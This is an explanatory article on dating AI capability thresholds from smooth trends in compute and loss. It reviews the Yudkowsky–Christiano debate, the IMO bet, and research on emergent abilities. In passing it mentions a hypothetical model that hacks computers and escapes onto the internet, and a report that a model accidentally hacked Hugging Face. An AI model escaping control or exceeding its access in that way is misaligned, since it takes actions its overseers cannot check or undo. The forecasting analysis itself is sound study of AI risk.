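# Dating AI capability thresholds from smooth trends in compute and loss

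## What a smooth trend measures and what a threshold event is

Trend extrapolation is one of the main ways of forecasting artificial intelligence (AI). A forecaster takes a quantity that has changed at a fairly steady pace for years, most often the computation used to train the largest models, and extends the trend into the future. The forecast is the date when the trend reaches the level at which some important event should happen. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) credits the idea to Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who started from the number of operations per second in a human brain. In 1988 Moravec forecast that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly whatever people can do, would arrive in 2010.

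The trends are fairly well documented, since several groups measure them and publish the numbers. But a chart of computing power over time doesn't show how much computing power a model needs before it can replace an accountant. Forecasters disagree about whether an educated guess at that amount is good enough to date the threshold.

### What the trend lines measure

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. To train one, developers run text through it, compare its prediction of each next word with the actual next word, and repeatedly adjust the numbers a little. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation). According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, the training compute of the most compute-intensive language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. That is 0.7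 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP in 2020. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5×10^26 FLOP, or five thousand times as much. Forecasters plot these numbers on a logarithmic scale, where growth by a constant factor each year appears as a straight line.

Researchers also keep finding ways to get the same result with less compute, which is called algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* cites a 2022 estimate, with wide uncertainty, that the compute needed for a fixed score on ImageNet, a test of image recognition, halved roughly every nine months.

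Effective compute multiplies the two. If a developer uses four times the FLOP and a method that needs only a third as many FLOP for the same result, effective compute has grown twelvefold. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a review of past forecasts on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, puts its recent growth at about 10.7 times a year, from roughly 3.6 for physical compute and 3.0 for algorithms. The dashboard's figure of 5 times a year for physical compute would make the total higher, so 10.7 is only approximate. The unit also needs a base year. A threshold of 10^30 FLOP "with 2023 algorithms" takes fewer than 10^30 physical FLOP to reach in 2026, because 2026 algorithms need fewer operations for the same result.

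Pretraining loss is the most basic measure of what training produces, rather than what goes into it. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly the resulting "base model" predicts text it has not seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in a sentence, the model gave some probability to the token that actually came next, and the loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. It is also called log-perplexity. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score zero.

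In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's own series. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, put GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Undoing the logarithm gives a feel for the scale: a loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37% on the correct next token, and 0.76 to 47%. So ten percentage points of next-token prediction, on a test set of OpenAI's own code, separate the first ChatGPT from a model that does new mathematics. (The comparison may be a little rough, because OpenAI changed how it cuts text into tokens along the way.)

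Loss is regular in a way that makes it attractive to forecasters. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, write it as a power law in effective compute,

$$L = A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is effective compute and $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants that researchers fit to data. ($L$ here is the part of the loss that training can remove; some of any text is unpredictable.) With the constants from a well-known 2022 study, halving $L$ takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. The same paper concedes that it isn't obvious how to get from loss to usefulness. Loss also leaves out a large part of how developers now build models. As Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out, it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn among other things to write code and solve science problems.

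Benchmarks measure something closer to useful work. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the score usually runs from 0 to 100%, so every benchmark has a ceiling. Models keep reaching these ceilings, so Epoch AI also combines many benchmarks into one capability index, on which GPT-5 scores 150. The best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the arrival in late 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

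The time horizon expresses ability in units that an outsider can picture. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, defines it as the time that skilled people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast episode with one of the paper's authors, uses the example of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's leading model at the end of 2025, which had a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. That is how long the tasks take a person, and the model may finish them much faster.

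### Threshold events

Compute is an input, and a company decides how much of it to buy. Loss, benchmark scores and time horizons are intermediate measures, which researchers get by testing the finished model on material they chose. People outside the field have little reason to care about inputs or intermediate measures for their own sake. Governments, employers and AI companies plan for threshold events, which happen in the world when some ability reaches a level that matters for a decision.

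The most familiar case is the automation of a job, such as a software company handing all its bug-fixing to a model and no longer paying people to do it. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified consists of real problems from open-source software projects, with automatic tests of whether a model has fixed them. But METR found in a March 2026 note that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests. A company that read the score as the share of its bug-fixing already automated would have overestimated that share by about a factor of two, even though the benchmark is built from bug-fixing tasks.

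A dangerous-capability line is a level of ability at which a model could help someone do great harm. The usual example is a model that gives a person without laboratory training enough help to make a biological weapon. The threshold event involves more than the model, because the person also needs materials and has to get past existing safeguards. In the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise decision-makers to judge new capabilities by whether they meaningfully change existing risks. For biological weapons, that is a question about biosecurity as much as about AI.

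Transformative AI is the largest of the three events: AI whose effect on the economy is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. To make it something one can check, Epoch AI's essay on the compute-based framework dates it to the first year in which gross world product exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak. World output normally grows by around 3% a year, so this means growth some ten times faster than usual. (The essay also counts a similar leap in world energy use, or a fall in the human population below one billion, in case the economic statistics miss the change.)

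The date of a threshold event depends heavily on whether the event is defined as a technical capability, its deployment, or the transformation of society. Sarma and colleagues separate the three and cite a large survey of AI researchers, in which the median answer was 2047 for when machines will outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The respondents may not have thought the second question through, and the RAND study itself notes that a question's wording can shift such answers by ten to fifteen years. Even so, the median dates for machines being able to do the work and for machines actually doing it are 69 years apart.

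### From a trend to a date

Let $E_0$ be today's effective compute, $E^*$ the amount at which the event happens, and $g$ the growth rate in orders of magnitude a year. If growth is steady, effective compute after $t$ years is

$$\log_{10} E(t) = \log_{10} E_0 + g\,t$$

The event happens when $E(t)$ equals $E^*$. Solving for $t$ gives the crossing date, in years from now:

$$t^* = \frac{\log_{10} E^* - \log_{10} E_0}{g}$$

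Astral Codex Ten calls this "simple division", and it is: the distance left to cover, over the speed. Take round numbers. If effective compute now stands at 10^27 FLOP and the event needs 10^32, the distance is five orders of magnitude. At growth of 3.6 times a year, which is what prominent forecasts of the early 2020s assumed for effective compute, $g$ is $\log_{10} 3.6$, or about 0.56, and the wait is 9.0 years. At the more recent estimate of 10.7 times a year, $g$ is about 1.03 and the wait is 4.9 years. (It is a coincidence that 3.6 is also the physical-compute part of the newer estimate.)

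Now suppose the forecaster has the threshold wrong by $d$ orders of magnitude, so that the forecast uses $\log_{10} E^* + d$ where it should have used $\log_{10} E^*$. Subtract the true date from the forecast one:

$$\Delta t = \frac{\log_{10} E^* + d - \log_{10} E_0}{g} - \frac{\log_{10} E^* - \log_{10} E_0}{g} = \frac{d}{g}$$

Both $E_0$ and $E^*$ have dropped out, so the effect of an error doesn't depend on how far off the event is. An error of three orders of magnitude shifts the date by 5.4 years at the slower growth rate and by 2.9 years at the faster one. An error that large is plausible. Epoch AI's essay, written in May 2023, centres its guess at the requirement for transformative AI near 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude.

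Whether 2.9 years is a small error depends on what the date is for. In the example above, the whole wait was 4.9 years, so a threshold a thousand times lower than expected would leave two years to prepare. Faster growth shortens the error and the wait in the same proportion, so the error is 60% of the wait at either growth rate.

Errors in $g$, by contrast, grow with the distance to the threshold. Using the slower rate when the faster one is true puts the date 4.1 years too late for a threshold five orders of magnitude away, and 8.3 years too late for one ten orders away. $g$ also changes over time. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight segments to OpenAI's loss figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Dividing distance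 by rate also works on a loss scale, so going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old pace and under five months at the new one.

The only thresholds whose positions everyone knows are those that people set on the trend themselves. Pachocki proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to pass each limit until their ability to understand and monitor their models has reached a set milestone. If a company set its limit at a loss of 0.70, anyone with the loss series could estimate when the company would reach it, and only the slope would be uncertain. But the company would not know whether the ability it worries about appears at 0.70 or had already appeared at 0.74.

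### Jumps and crossings

When people call an AI development sudden, they can mean either that the underlying quantity jumped much further in one step than its past pace would allow, or that it moved at its usual pace and crossed a threshold. For example, a river that rises two centimetres an hour will eventually overtop its levee, and the people behind the levee will experience a sudden flood even though the river kept rising at the same rate.

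The programmer Simon Willison wrote in January 2026 that two models from the last weeks of 2025, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, felt like a moment when incremental improvement "tips across an invisible capability line" and many harder coding problems open up at once. This is one experienced user's impression of a threshold being crossed, with no measurement behind it. The best models around that date are a few points apart on Epoch AI's capability index.

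A smooth trend can also be fast. An earlier Astral Codex Ten post, about the researcher Tom Davidson's model of AI progress, compares such a trend to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though every point is at nearly the same height as the points a millimetre away. In Davidson's model, AI goes from 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years without a sudden jump.

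A jump and a crossing cause problems for different parts of the calculation. A jump breaks the first equation, in which effective compute or ability keeps growing at $g$. Someone who objects to trend forecasts on that ground has to argue that AI progress is or will be discontinuous, and the straight lines of the past decade are evidence against them. Someone who objects that thresholds are unknown can accept the straight line, and even accept that $g$ will never change, because their objection depends only on nobody knowing $E^*$. When OpenAI's loss series came out, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that no one on Earth had predicted which capabilities would fall where along the curve, but he did not complain about its shape (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

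## The objection and its premises

The objection is that nobody knows $E^*$, the effective compute at which an event will happen. Its best-known statements are an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky and a comment thread in which several people who follow AI closely argued about what GPT-3 had shown. Both date from the autumn of 2021, about a year before ChatGPT came out.

### A law that dates nothing

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, criticized forecasts that use biology to estimate how much computing power general AI needs, such as those by Moravec and Ajeya Cotra. The essay includes a joke called Moore's Law of Mad Science, which states that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the Earth falls by one point every 18 months. Even if people knew this law was exactly true, and therefore that the danger grows every year, they couldn't predict when the Earth will be destroyed, because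 nobody knows what the minimum IQ is today.

Some made-up numbers illustrate how large the gap can be. Suppose the cleverest person who would want to destroy the Earth has an IQ of 160. If the minimum IQ needed to do it is 165 today, we have seven and a half years under the law. If it is 180, we have thirty years, though the law is equally true in both cases.

Yudkowsky then says the date of general AI depends on three factors. The first is the computing power available over time, whose growth looks steady on a graph. The second is how much people know about algorithms and cognition, where progress is much harder to quantify. The third is how much computing power it takes to build general AI at a given level of knowledge, and "about this we know almost nothing". As knowledge grows, the required amount falls while the available amount rises. The two lines will cross at some point, but a forecaster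 who can plot only the available amount can't say when.

Knowledge of algorithms is less uncertain than it was in 2021, and the estimates of algorithmic progress used to calculate effective compute roughly measure it. But researchers get those estimates from tasks that models can already do. To apply them to an ability that no model has yet, a forecaster has to assume that better methods bring that ability closer at the same rate. The remaining factor is $E^*$ itself, which can't be determined by measuring algorithmic progress.

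Much of the essay argues that biology can't supply $E^*$ either. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and nobody would forecast general AI for the year in which computers can draw 20 watts. Yudkowsky thinks counting the brain's operations is no better, because an AI would differ from a brain as much in how it uses operations as in how it uses energy. Someone could accept this and still hope to find $E^*$ another way, for example by testing models. The objection to trend forecasts requires only that nobody has found it so far.

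### Questions for a forecaster

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer known for an essay on the idea that bigger models keep getting better, argued against forecasting from loss, which might seem a better basis than computing power because it measures something a model does. The argument appeared in the comments on a debate between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects AI to transform the world more gradually than Yudkowsky does. Matthew Barnett, who writes forecasting questions about AI, had posted a chart of progress on Penn Treebank, a standard body of test text. GPT-3 was perhaps a year or two ahead of the trend, which Barnett didn't find very shocking.

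Gwern answered that the chart left out everything people cared about in GPT-3. The chart measured loss in bits per character, which is the average loss per character using base-two logarithms. It isn't obvious from these scores that a model at 0.80 will be useful when one at 0.90 is largely useless and one at 0.95 is a toy. Gwern then imagined asking a forecaster who extrapolates the curve at what score a model could hack computers and escape onto the internet, when models will solve Winograd schemas (a well-known test of working out what a pronoun refers to), and how much economic value the next 0.01 reduction will bring. The forecaster can say how much computer time that reduction will require, but can't answer any of these questions.

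Gwern made an exception for games, because a Go program's Elo rating measures how often it wins, which is what people want to know. Another commenter, Vaniver, explained that a forecast for Go could be made by finding where the trend in the programs' ratings meets a horizontal line at the level of human professionals. The threshold here is on the same scale as the trend, unlike the thresholds for hacking and most of the events people plan for.

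Yudkowsky sided with Gwern in the thread and added a thought experiment. Someone who had watched AI develop on a few other planets would know where the important events fall on the smooth curves, and could use Earth's curves to date them here. We haven't watched other planets, "so the trends don't tell us much we want to know". The objection is therefore about missing data. A regular connection between loss and hacking may well exist, but people have only one history to learn it from, and they are partway through it.

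A few months later, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), most of them at Anthropic, drew the same contrast in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, writing that the loss of large models is predictable while their specific abilities are not. One of their examples was three-digit addition, which the smaller versions of GPT-3 almost never got right and the largest usually did. They also thought that predictable loss makes it easier for companies to justify spending more on the next model, and that unpredictable abilities make it hard to foresee what releasing that model will do. The paper established that abilities had surprised people, but not whether someone with better measurements could have foreseen them.

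### The argument step by step

Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. Forecasters can extrapolate the inputs to AI, and the loss, some years ahead.
2. What people need to date is the moment when some ability reaches a level that matters.
3. Nobody knows the function that links the inputs, or the loss, to that level of ability.
4. So the trend does not date the event.

The people who make this argument don't fully believe premise 1, though the argument doesn't depend on their doubts. Gwern thinks a long trend is made up of successive S-curves, each from a separate discovery, and that progress stops if the next discovery isn't made. Yudkowsky recalls asking the futurist Ray Kurzweil, in about 2004, how Moore's law could continue at the same pace for decades after machines had matched human intelligence, when the machines would by then be doing the chip research. If Yudkowsky's doubt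 is justified, the trend is least reliable close to the events people most want to date.

Whether premise 2 holds depends on the event. Yudkowsky gives the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. The first version was a clear forerunner, but only AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding those shapes. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, gives a more extreme hypothetical in which an AI's effective IQ triples every year but people can measure it only vaguely. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads only to a paper in a third-tier journal, but it transforms society in the year it goes from 66 to 200. Researchers later find the right measure and see that the pace was the same throughout.

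The objection depends mostly on premise 3, which is easy to read too much into. The premise doesn't imply that abilities are random or that they jump, and it doesn't specify how uncertain people are about a threshold. The conclusion should depend on the size of that uncertainty, since a factor of two is very different from a factor of a trillion.

### How much follows

In the most extreme version of the objection, the trend carries no information about the date. Yudkowsky comes close to this view in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, where an imaginary Moravec defends 2010 as at least a sensible central guess. Yudkowsky replies that the estimate is so bad that people should discard it and start over. He does not even accept that general AI is about as likely to need more hardware than a brain as it is to need less.

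That may be fair to one estimate from biology, but as a claim about trends it goes too far. Take a forecaster who thinks the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next twelve orders of magnitude of effective compute, which is close to knowing nothing. At the faster of the two growth rates used earlier, the chance of crossing the threshold next year is about 9%, and at the slower one it is about 5%. So the speed of the trend matters even to someone with almost no idea where the threshold is. (Someone could object to the twelve orders of magnitude, but then they should say what they would put in their place.)

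A more moderate conclusion is that the trend shows only direction. The joke law illustrates this, because people who knew it would know that they had a growing problem. This conclusion also fits the rest of the essay, in which Yudkowsky is confident that general AI will arrive eventually but doubts that anyone can predict when. People foresaw nuclear weapons and heavier-than-air flight without foreseeing the dates, 1945 and 1903. Another participant in the comment thread made a similar point about computer chips, in defence of trend lines. Nobody could have used a chart of transistor density to work out when the density would be high enough for the iPhone to appear, but the chart was still useful because it showed that more surprises of that size were coming.

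Premises 1 to 3 strictly support only a conclusion about direction, and even that requires the small extra assumption that more effective compute never makes the event harder to bring about.

The mildest reading is that the trend gives a wide interval. In Yudkowsky's essay, a character called Humbali, whom Yudkowsky plainly dislikes, argues for this reading. Humbali says general AI is unlikely to exist yet if the best supercomputers can do only ten million operations a second, and likely to exist if they can do ten quintillion. That range covers twelve orders of magnitude, or about forty years at the imaginary Moravec's rate of three orders per ten years of Moore's law. Yudkowsky replies that the truth could easily fall inside such a wide range by coincidence.

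He has a point, but careful people on his side of the argument end up giving intervals of this kind. Vaniver expected that language models could do significant security analysis of software sometime between 2020 and 2050, and admitted to being very unsure when. Models were doing it by 2026. That was within the interval, but a company that had planned for the midpoint, 2035, would have been about nine years late.

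To give an interval, a forecaster has to reject part of premise 3 and hold that some evidence rules out very low and very high thresholds, even if nobody can say exactly where the threshold lies. People who think the trend gives only a direction believe that no such evidence exists, or that the proposed evidence, such as the comparison with the brain, is worthless.

### Christiano's forecasts and the olympiad bet

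Christiano had two replies, which attack different premises. In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), the essay that started the debate, he disputes premise 2. He argues that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one, which will already have enormous effects. He therefore expected world output to double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. If effects build up this way, they can't be assigned a single date.

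This reply is reasonable for the economy as a whole, because growth is continuous and a threshold such as 130% of the previous peak is arbitrary. It works less well for other events. A commenter in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage*, a later discussion on the forum LessWrong, observed that people might be unharmed by an AI that can design 90% of a pathogen but killed by one that can design all of it. Yudkowsky made the general point by noting that an almost critical nuclear reactor existed only about an hour before the first critical one.

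Christiano's other reply came in the comment thread, where he called Yudkowsky's position "totally bogus". If the complaint was that people don't care about loss, he was happy to forecast things they do care about, such as the jobs AI does, the money people pay for it, or its scores on benchmarks. He guessed that machine translation was worth about $100 million a year and that its value would grow more like twofold than tenfold a year. With steady doubling, it would reach $1 billion in a little over three years. This reply avoids premise 3 without refuting it, because the forecast doesn't require a function from loss to revenue if revenue has its own trend and the threshold is an amount of revenue.

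But the method needs a quantity that is already growing. There is no revenue to extrapolate for something no model has done yet, and Yudkowsky answered that general AI, superintelligence and the end of the world are all milestones of that sort. Christiano and Barnett replied that if important abilities arrive in ways that trends miss, he should be able to name one in advance and bet on it. This is a real weakness in his position, and Yudkowsky conceded that the right milestone is much easier to pick out afterwards.

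Yudkowsky and Christiano did find one bet, on whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Christiano first said less than 4%, then raised his estimate to 8% after looking at old problems and medal cut-offs. The forecasting site Metaculus was also at 8%, with a median date of 2039. In July 2025 Google and OpenAI both announced models that solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost.

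This outcome does not show that trend forecasting failed. Christiano (2022) had written in advance, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, that the bet would reveal little about extrapolation, because there was almost no trend in theorem-proving to extrapolate. Yudkowsky had given the outcome twice as much probability, which is mild evidence in his favor, but he also considered it less likely than not. Reaching the threshold was also partly luck. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already do, and the sixth was far harder than any they had solved. If the exam had included one more hard problem, the same models would probably have missed gold, and the milestone would have come at least a year later.

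Christiano had also said that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. Seeing one threshold crossed would therefore give him evidence about where another lies. This is hard to reconcile with the strictest version of premise 3, since he would be using the crossings already observed in place of the other planets.

### Barnett on the link from loss to tasks

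Barnett disputed premise 3. He told Yudkowsky that loss is one general measure of a language model and that there are many others for particular tasks. Researchers study how loss relates to these task measures, he said, and the relation is often regular. Google had tested a chatbot by asking people whether its replies were sensible and specific, and the scores lay close to a straight line when plotted against perplexity. Barnett allowed for exceptions, possibly including arithmetic, but expected them to be harder to find than the regular cases. He also found it a bit suspicious that the supposedly sudden things were always ones nobody could measure.

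This shows that premise 3 is not true in general. When a task has a good test and several models have already been plotted, a forecaster can fit the link and extend it. The chatbot result is an example, although a rating for sensible replies is quite different from the events people plan for. Gwern asked who had used such a link in advance, and whether Barnett could name anyone who had said in 2018 how large a model would have to be to start learning new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. Barnett said no, but added that this was a much more specific question than whether models would reach GPT-3's measured level, and that people in the field rarely made specific predictions of any kind.

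In the LessWrong discussion of the same question, one participant gave the most useful version of Barnett's idea. If a benchmark measures hacking well, and performance on it changes predictably with scale, then forecasters can estimate the scale at which models will reach a given level before anyone trains a model that large. The person they were answering agreed in principle but hadn't seen it work. In the cases they remembered, either scores on the benchmark hadn't changed very smoothly with scale, or they had stopped tracking performance on the real task at an unexpected time. This was only their impression, and they gave few details.

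If that impression is right, forecasters face a trade-off between premises 1 and 3. Loss is smooth but only distantly related to anything people care about. A measure closer to the event makes premise 3 less of a problem, but it may also be more irregular, which would undermine premise 1. Gwern had already complained in 2021 that scores on useful tasks were "wildly jumpy" compared with the perplexity curve.

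Hacking, Gwern's own example, has since become a test case. Epoch AI built a version of its capability index for developing software exploits and breaking into realistic systems, which measures hacking ability much more directly than bits per character does. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* reports that two models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored far above the earlier trend on this index. Even a forecaster who knew which score on this index to look for would have predicted too late a date by extending that trend.

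## How steady improvement produces sudden success

People know roughly what form the missing function in premise 3 takes for one large class of tasks, those with many steps that all have to go right. That form helps explain why the threshold is so easy to misplace, because a model can get steadily better at the single steps for years and still fail nearly every whole task.

### Fifty steps in a row

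Suppose a task has $r$ steps and a model gets each one right with probability $q$. The probability of completing the task is

$$P = q^r$$

The steps don't have to be independent, because *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) defines $q$ as the chance of getting a step right given that all the earlier ones went right. The table gives the results for a task of 50 steps and the length of task that the same model would complete half the time.

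| Reliability per step ($q$) | Success on 50 steps | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 7 |
| 0.95 | 8% | 14 |
| 0.99 | 61% | 69 |
| 0.999 | 95% | 693 |

If a task has $r = 50$ independent steps that must all succeed, raising the reliability of each step, $q$, from 0.90 to 0.95 halves the errors per step but adds only about seven percentage points to the task's success rate, while raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 adds 53. The slope of the success curve is $r q^{r-1}$, so a tiny gain in reliability raises success about a hundred times as much at 0.99 as at 0.90. Someone who tests only whole tasks will therefore see very little improvement for a long time.

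The last column gives the time horizon in steps instead of hours, found by solving $q^H = 1/2$ for the length $H$. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the general version of this formula to argue that ever smaller gains on single steps can produce rapid growth in the length of task a model can finish. The formula assumes that reliability stays constant through the task and that one mistake makes the whole task fail. The same paper reports that the first assumption is false for real models, and that the second may be false too because models sometimes correct their mistakes. A model with a per-step reliability of 0.90 that repairs half its mistakes has an effective reliability of 0.95.

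### Accuracy as a function of compute

Fogelson and colleagues bring compute into the formula by treating each token of an answer as a step. If the loss is $L$, the typical probability of the right token is $e^{-L}$. An answer that needs $T$ tokens to be right therefore succeeds with probability $(e^{-L})^T = e^{-LT}$. Substituting the power law $L = A\,C^{-\alpha}$ gives

$$\text{Accuracy}(C) = \exp\left(-A\,T\,C^{-\alpha}\right)$$

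Accuracy is close to zero when compute is small, because the exponent is a large negative number, and it approaches 100% as compute grows and the exponent rises towards zero. Accuracy plotted against the logarithm of compute follows an S-shaped curve, the Gompertz function, which is steepest at an accuracy of 37% and levels off slowly. The error rate near the top is about $LT$, so halving the remaining errors requires halving the loss, which takes roughly 90 times the compute.

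Changing $T$, the number of critical tokens, slides this curve along the compute axis without changing its shape. (Longer tasks do have steeper curves when plotted against $q$, which is how people usually describe them.) A forecaster who misjudges $T$ by a factor of two therefore misplaces the threshold by a factor of 90 in compute. That shifts the date by 1.9 years if effective compute grows by a factor of 10.7 a year, and by 3.5 years if it grows by a factor of 3.6. A factor of ten in $T$ shifts the date by more than six years even at the faster rate, and it is hard to see how anyone would establish whether a month of accounting has 2,000 critical tokens or 20,000.

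The same constants also make success less sudden than the table suggests. Raising accuracy from 5% to 50% takes about 13,000 times more compute, or four years at the faster rate. But those constants describe the loss on average text, and the loss on one kind of answer may fall much faster. The derivation also treats tokens as independent, ignores the part of the loss that training can't remove, and allows only one correct answer. It is more useful for explaining why scores on a task can stay flat and then climb than for calculating when they will.

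### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers noticed the flat stretches and the climbs before they agreed on the explanation. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues plotted published results against training compute. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models.

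Their main examples were eight tests, covering five families of models, in which the prompt contains at most a few worked examples. GPT-3's jump in arithmetic, which Ganguli and colleagues had also described, began at about 2×10^22 FLOP. LaMDA, a Google model, made the same jump at about 10^23. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, models trained with 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing, and models trained with 3 to 5×10^23 did much better.

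A stretch of flat performance can be badly misread, as happened with Word in Context, one of the eight tests. Models must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance. Its developers suspected the model's design and proposed trying a different one. Google's PaLM later beat chance with essentially GPT-3's design and eight times the compute.

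The survey also contains evidence that $E^*$ is not a fixed property of an ability. LaMDA's arithmetic threshold was about five times GPT-3's. On 14 other tasks, a mid-sized PaLM beat chance while larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not, perhaps because PaLM's training data was better. Effective compute is meant to account for such differences, but it uses an average over many tasks, and a particular ability may benefit much more or much less than that average.

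In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford replied with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, the paper behind the LessWrong discussion quoted earlier. They argued that the jumps came from how answers were scored. Their model is the one above, with the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a language model) in place of compute. As that number grows, the chance of a correct token rises smoothly, but a score that requires a whole string of correct tokens jumps.

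"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested four GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, then scored the same answers in two ways. Under exact matching, performance on the longer answers showed the familiar jump as model size increased. Performance improved gradually with size when the score was the number of tokens that would have to change to correct each answer. Testing on more problems also showed that even the small models got a few exactly right, more than chance would explain.

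"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examines the emergent abilities that others had listed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. More than 92% of these appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and a multiple-choice rule that gives credit only when the right option is the model's top choice. Replacing the multiple-choice rule with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth, made LaMDA's jumps disappear. The paper also creates a jump where nobody had reported one, by giving an image classifier credit only for labelling every image in a group correctly. The classifier had improved smoothly, but under this rule it seemed to leap.

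This is good evidence that scoring rules can produce jumps, and for arithmetic it is convincing. It is weaker evidence that the smooth curves are predictable. The four GPT-3 models had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so there are no measurements in the 26-fold gap between the two largest, where most of the change in performance happened. The paper says that language models may still have emergent abilities, and that only some of the claimed ones look like mirages.

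Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the argument. They measured the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks and found it improving in small models whose scores were still flat, but they argued that this didn't let anyone predict the scale at which the scores would start to rise.

### Jumps that survive a change of score

Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists thought the Stanford result did not fully dispel the idea of emergence, and several experiments support this view. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models on the same data and tested them on 12 datasets. On eight of these, performance improved from the start as loss fell. On MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and a set of mathematical word problems in two languages, performance stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2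 and then climbed. That value is specific to their training text and is not comparable with OpenAI's figures. They repeated the analysis for the two exams using the Brier score and the probability of the correct answer, and the turning point did not move.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) later found a reason why smooth scores can fail on multiple-choice tests. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive*, they followed individual questions through five model families. On a set of science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer correlated strongly with compute (above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. When they divided the correct answer's probability by the total for all the options, only 40% of questions still showed a correlation that strong, and using the Brier score didn't help.

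To predict when a model will choose the right answer, a forecaster would also need a trend for the wrong answers, because their probabilities change too. Say a model raises its probability for the right answer from 0.1% to 1%, while its probability for one tempting wrong answer goes from 0.05% to 2%. The model has become ten times better by the smooth measure, but it has switched from the right answer to the wrong one.

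Chance in training is another source of real jumps. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit ones. They repeated each training run with hundreds of random seeds, which changed the model's starting values and the order of the data. At many model sizes, the runs split into those that had learned to handle the longer numbers and those that hadn't, with few in between. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, but a researcher who trained one model per size could see a sudden jump. The split remained when the team measured loss instead of exact answers.

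They found the same split in a language model with half a billion parameters, after scrambling its last layers 80 times and retraining it on a mix of news and MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU questions, nearly every copy failed; with 10%, the copies split into two groups; and above 20%, they all reached at least the level of guessing. Much of this was about learning the answer format, so it is weak evidence about harder abilities. But if large models behave similarly, even a perfect forecaster could give only a probability that the next training run will reach the threshold, since companies can't afford hundreds of runs at full size.

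### Whether a smooth score makes success foreseeable

When the Stanford paper came out, the university's AI institute, HAI, titled one section of its write-up "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". That claim goes well beyond the experiments, which all rescored tasks that the largest models could already do, using answers the researchers already had. To predict when a capability will appear, a forecaster has to measure the smooth quantity while success is still close to zero and know what value of it counts as success.

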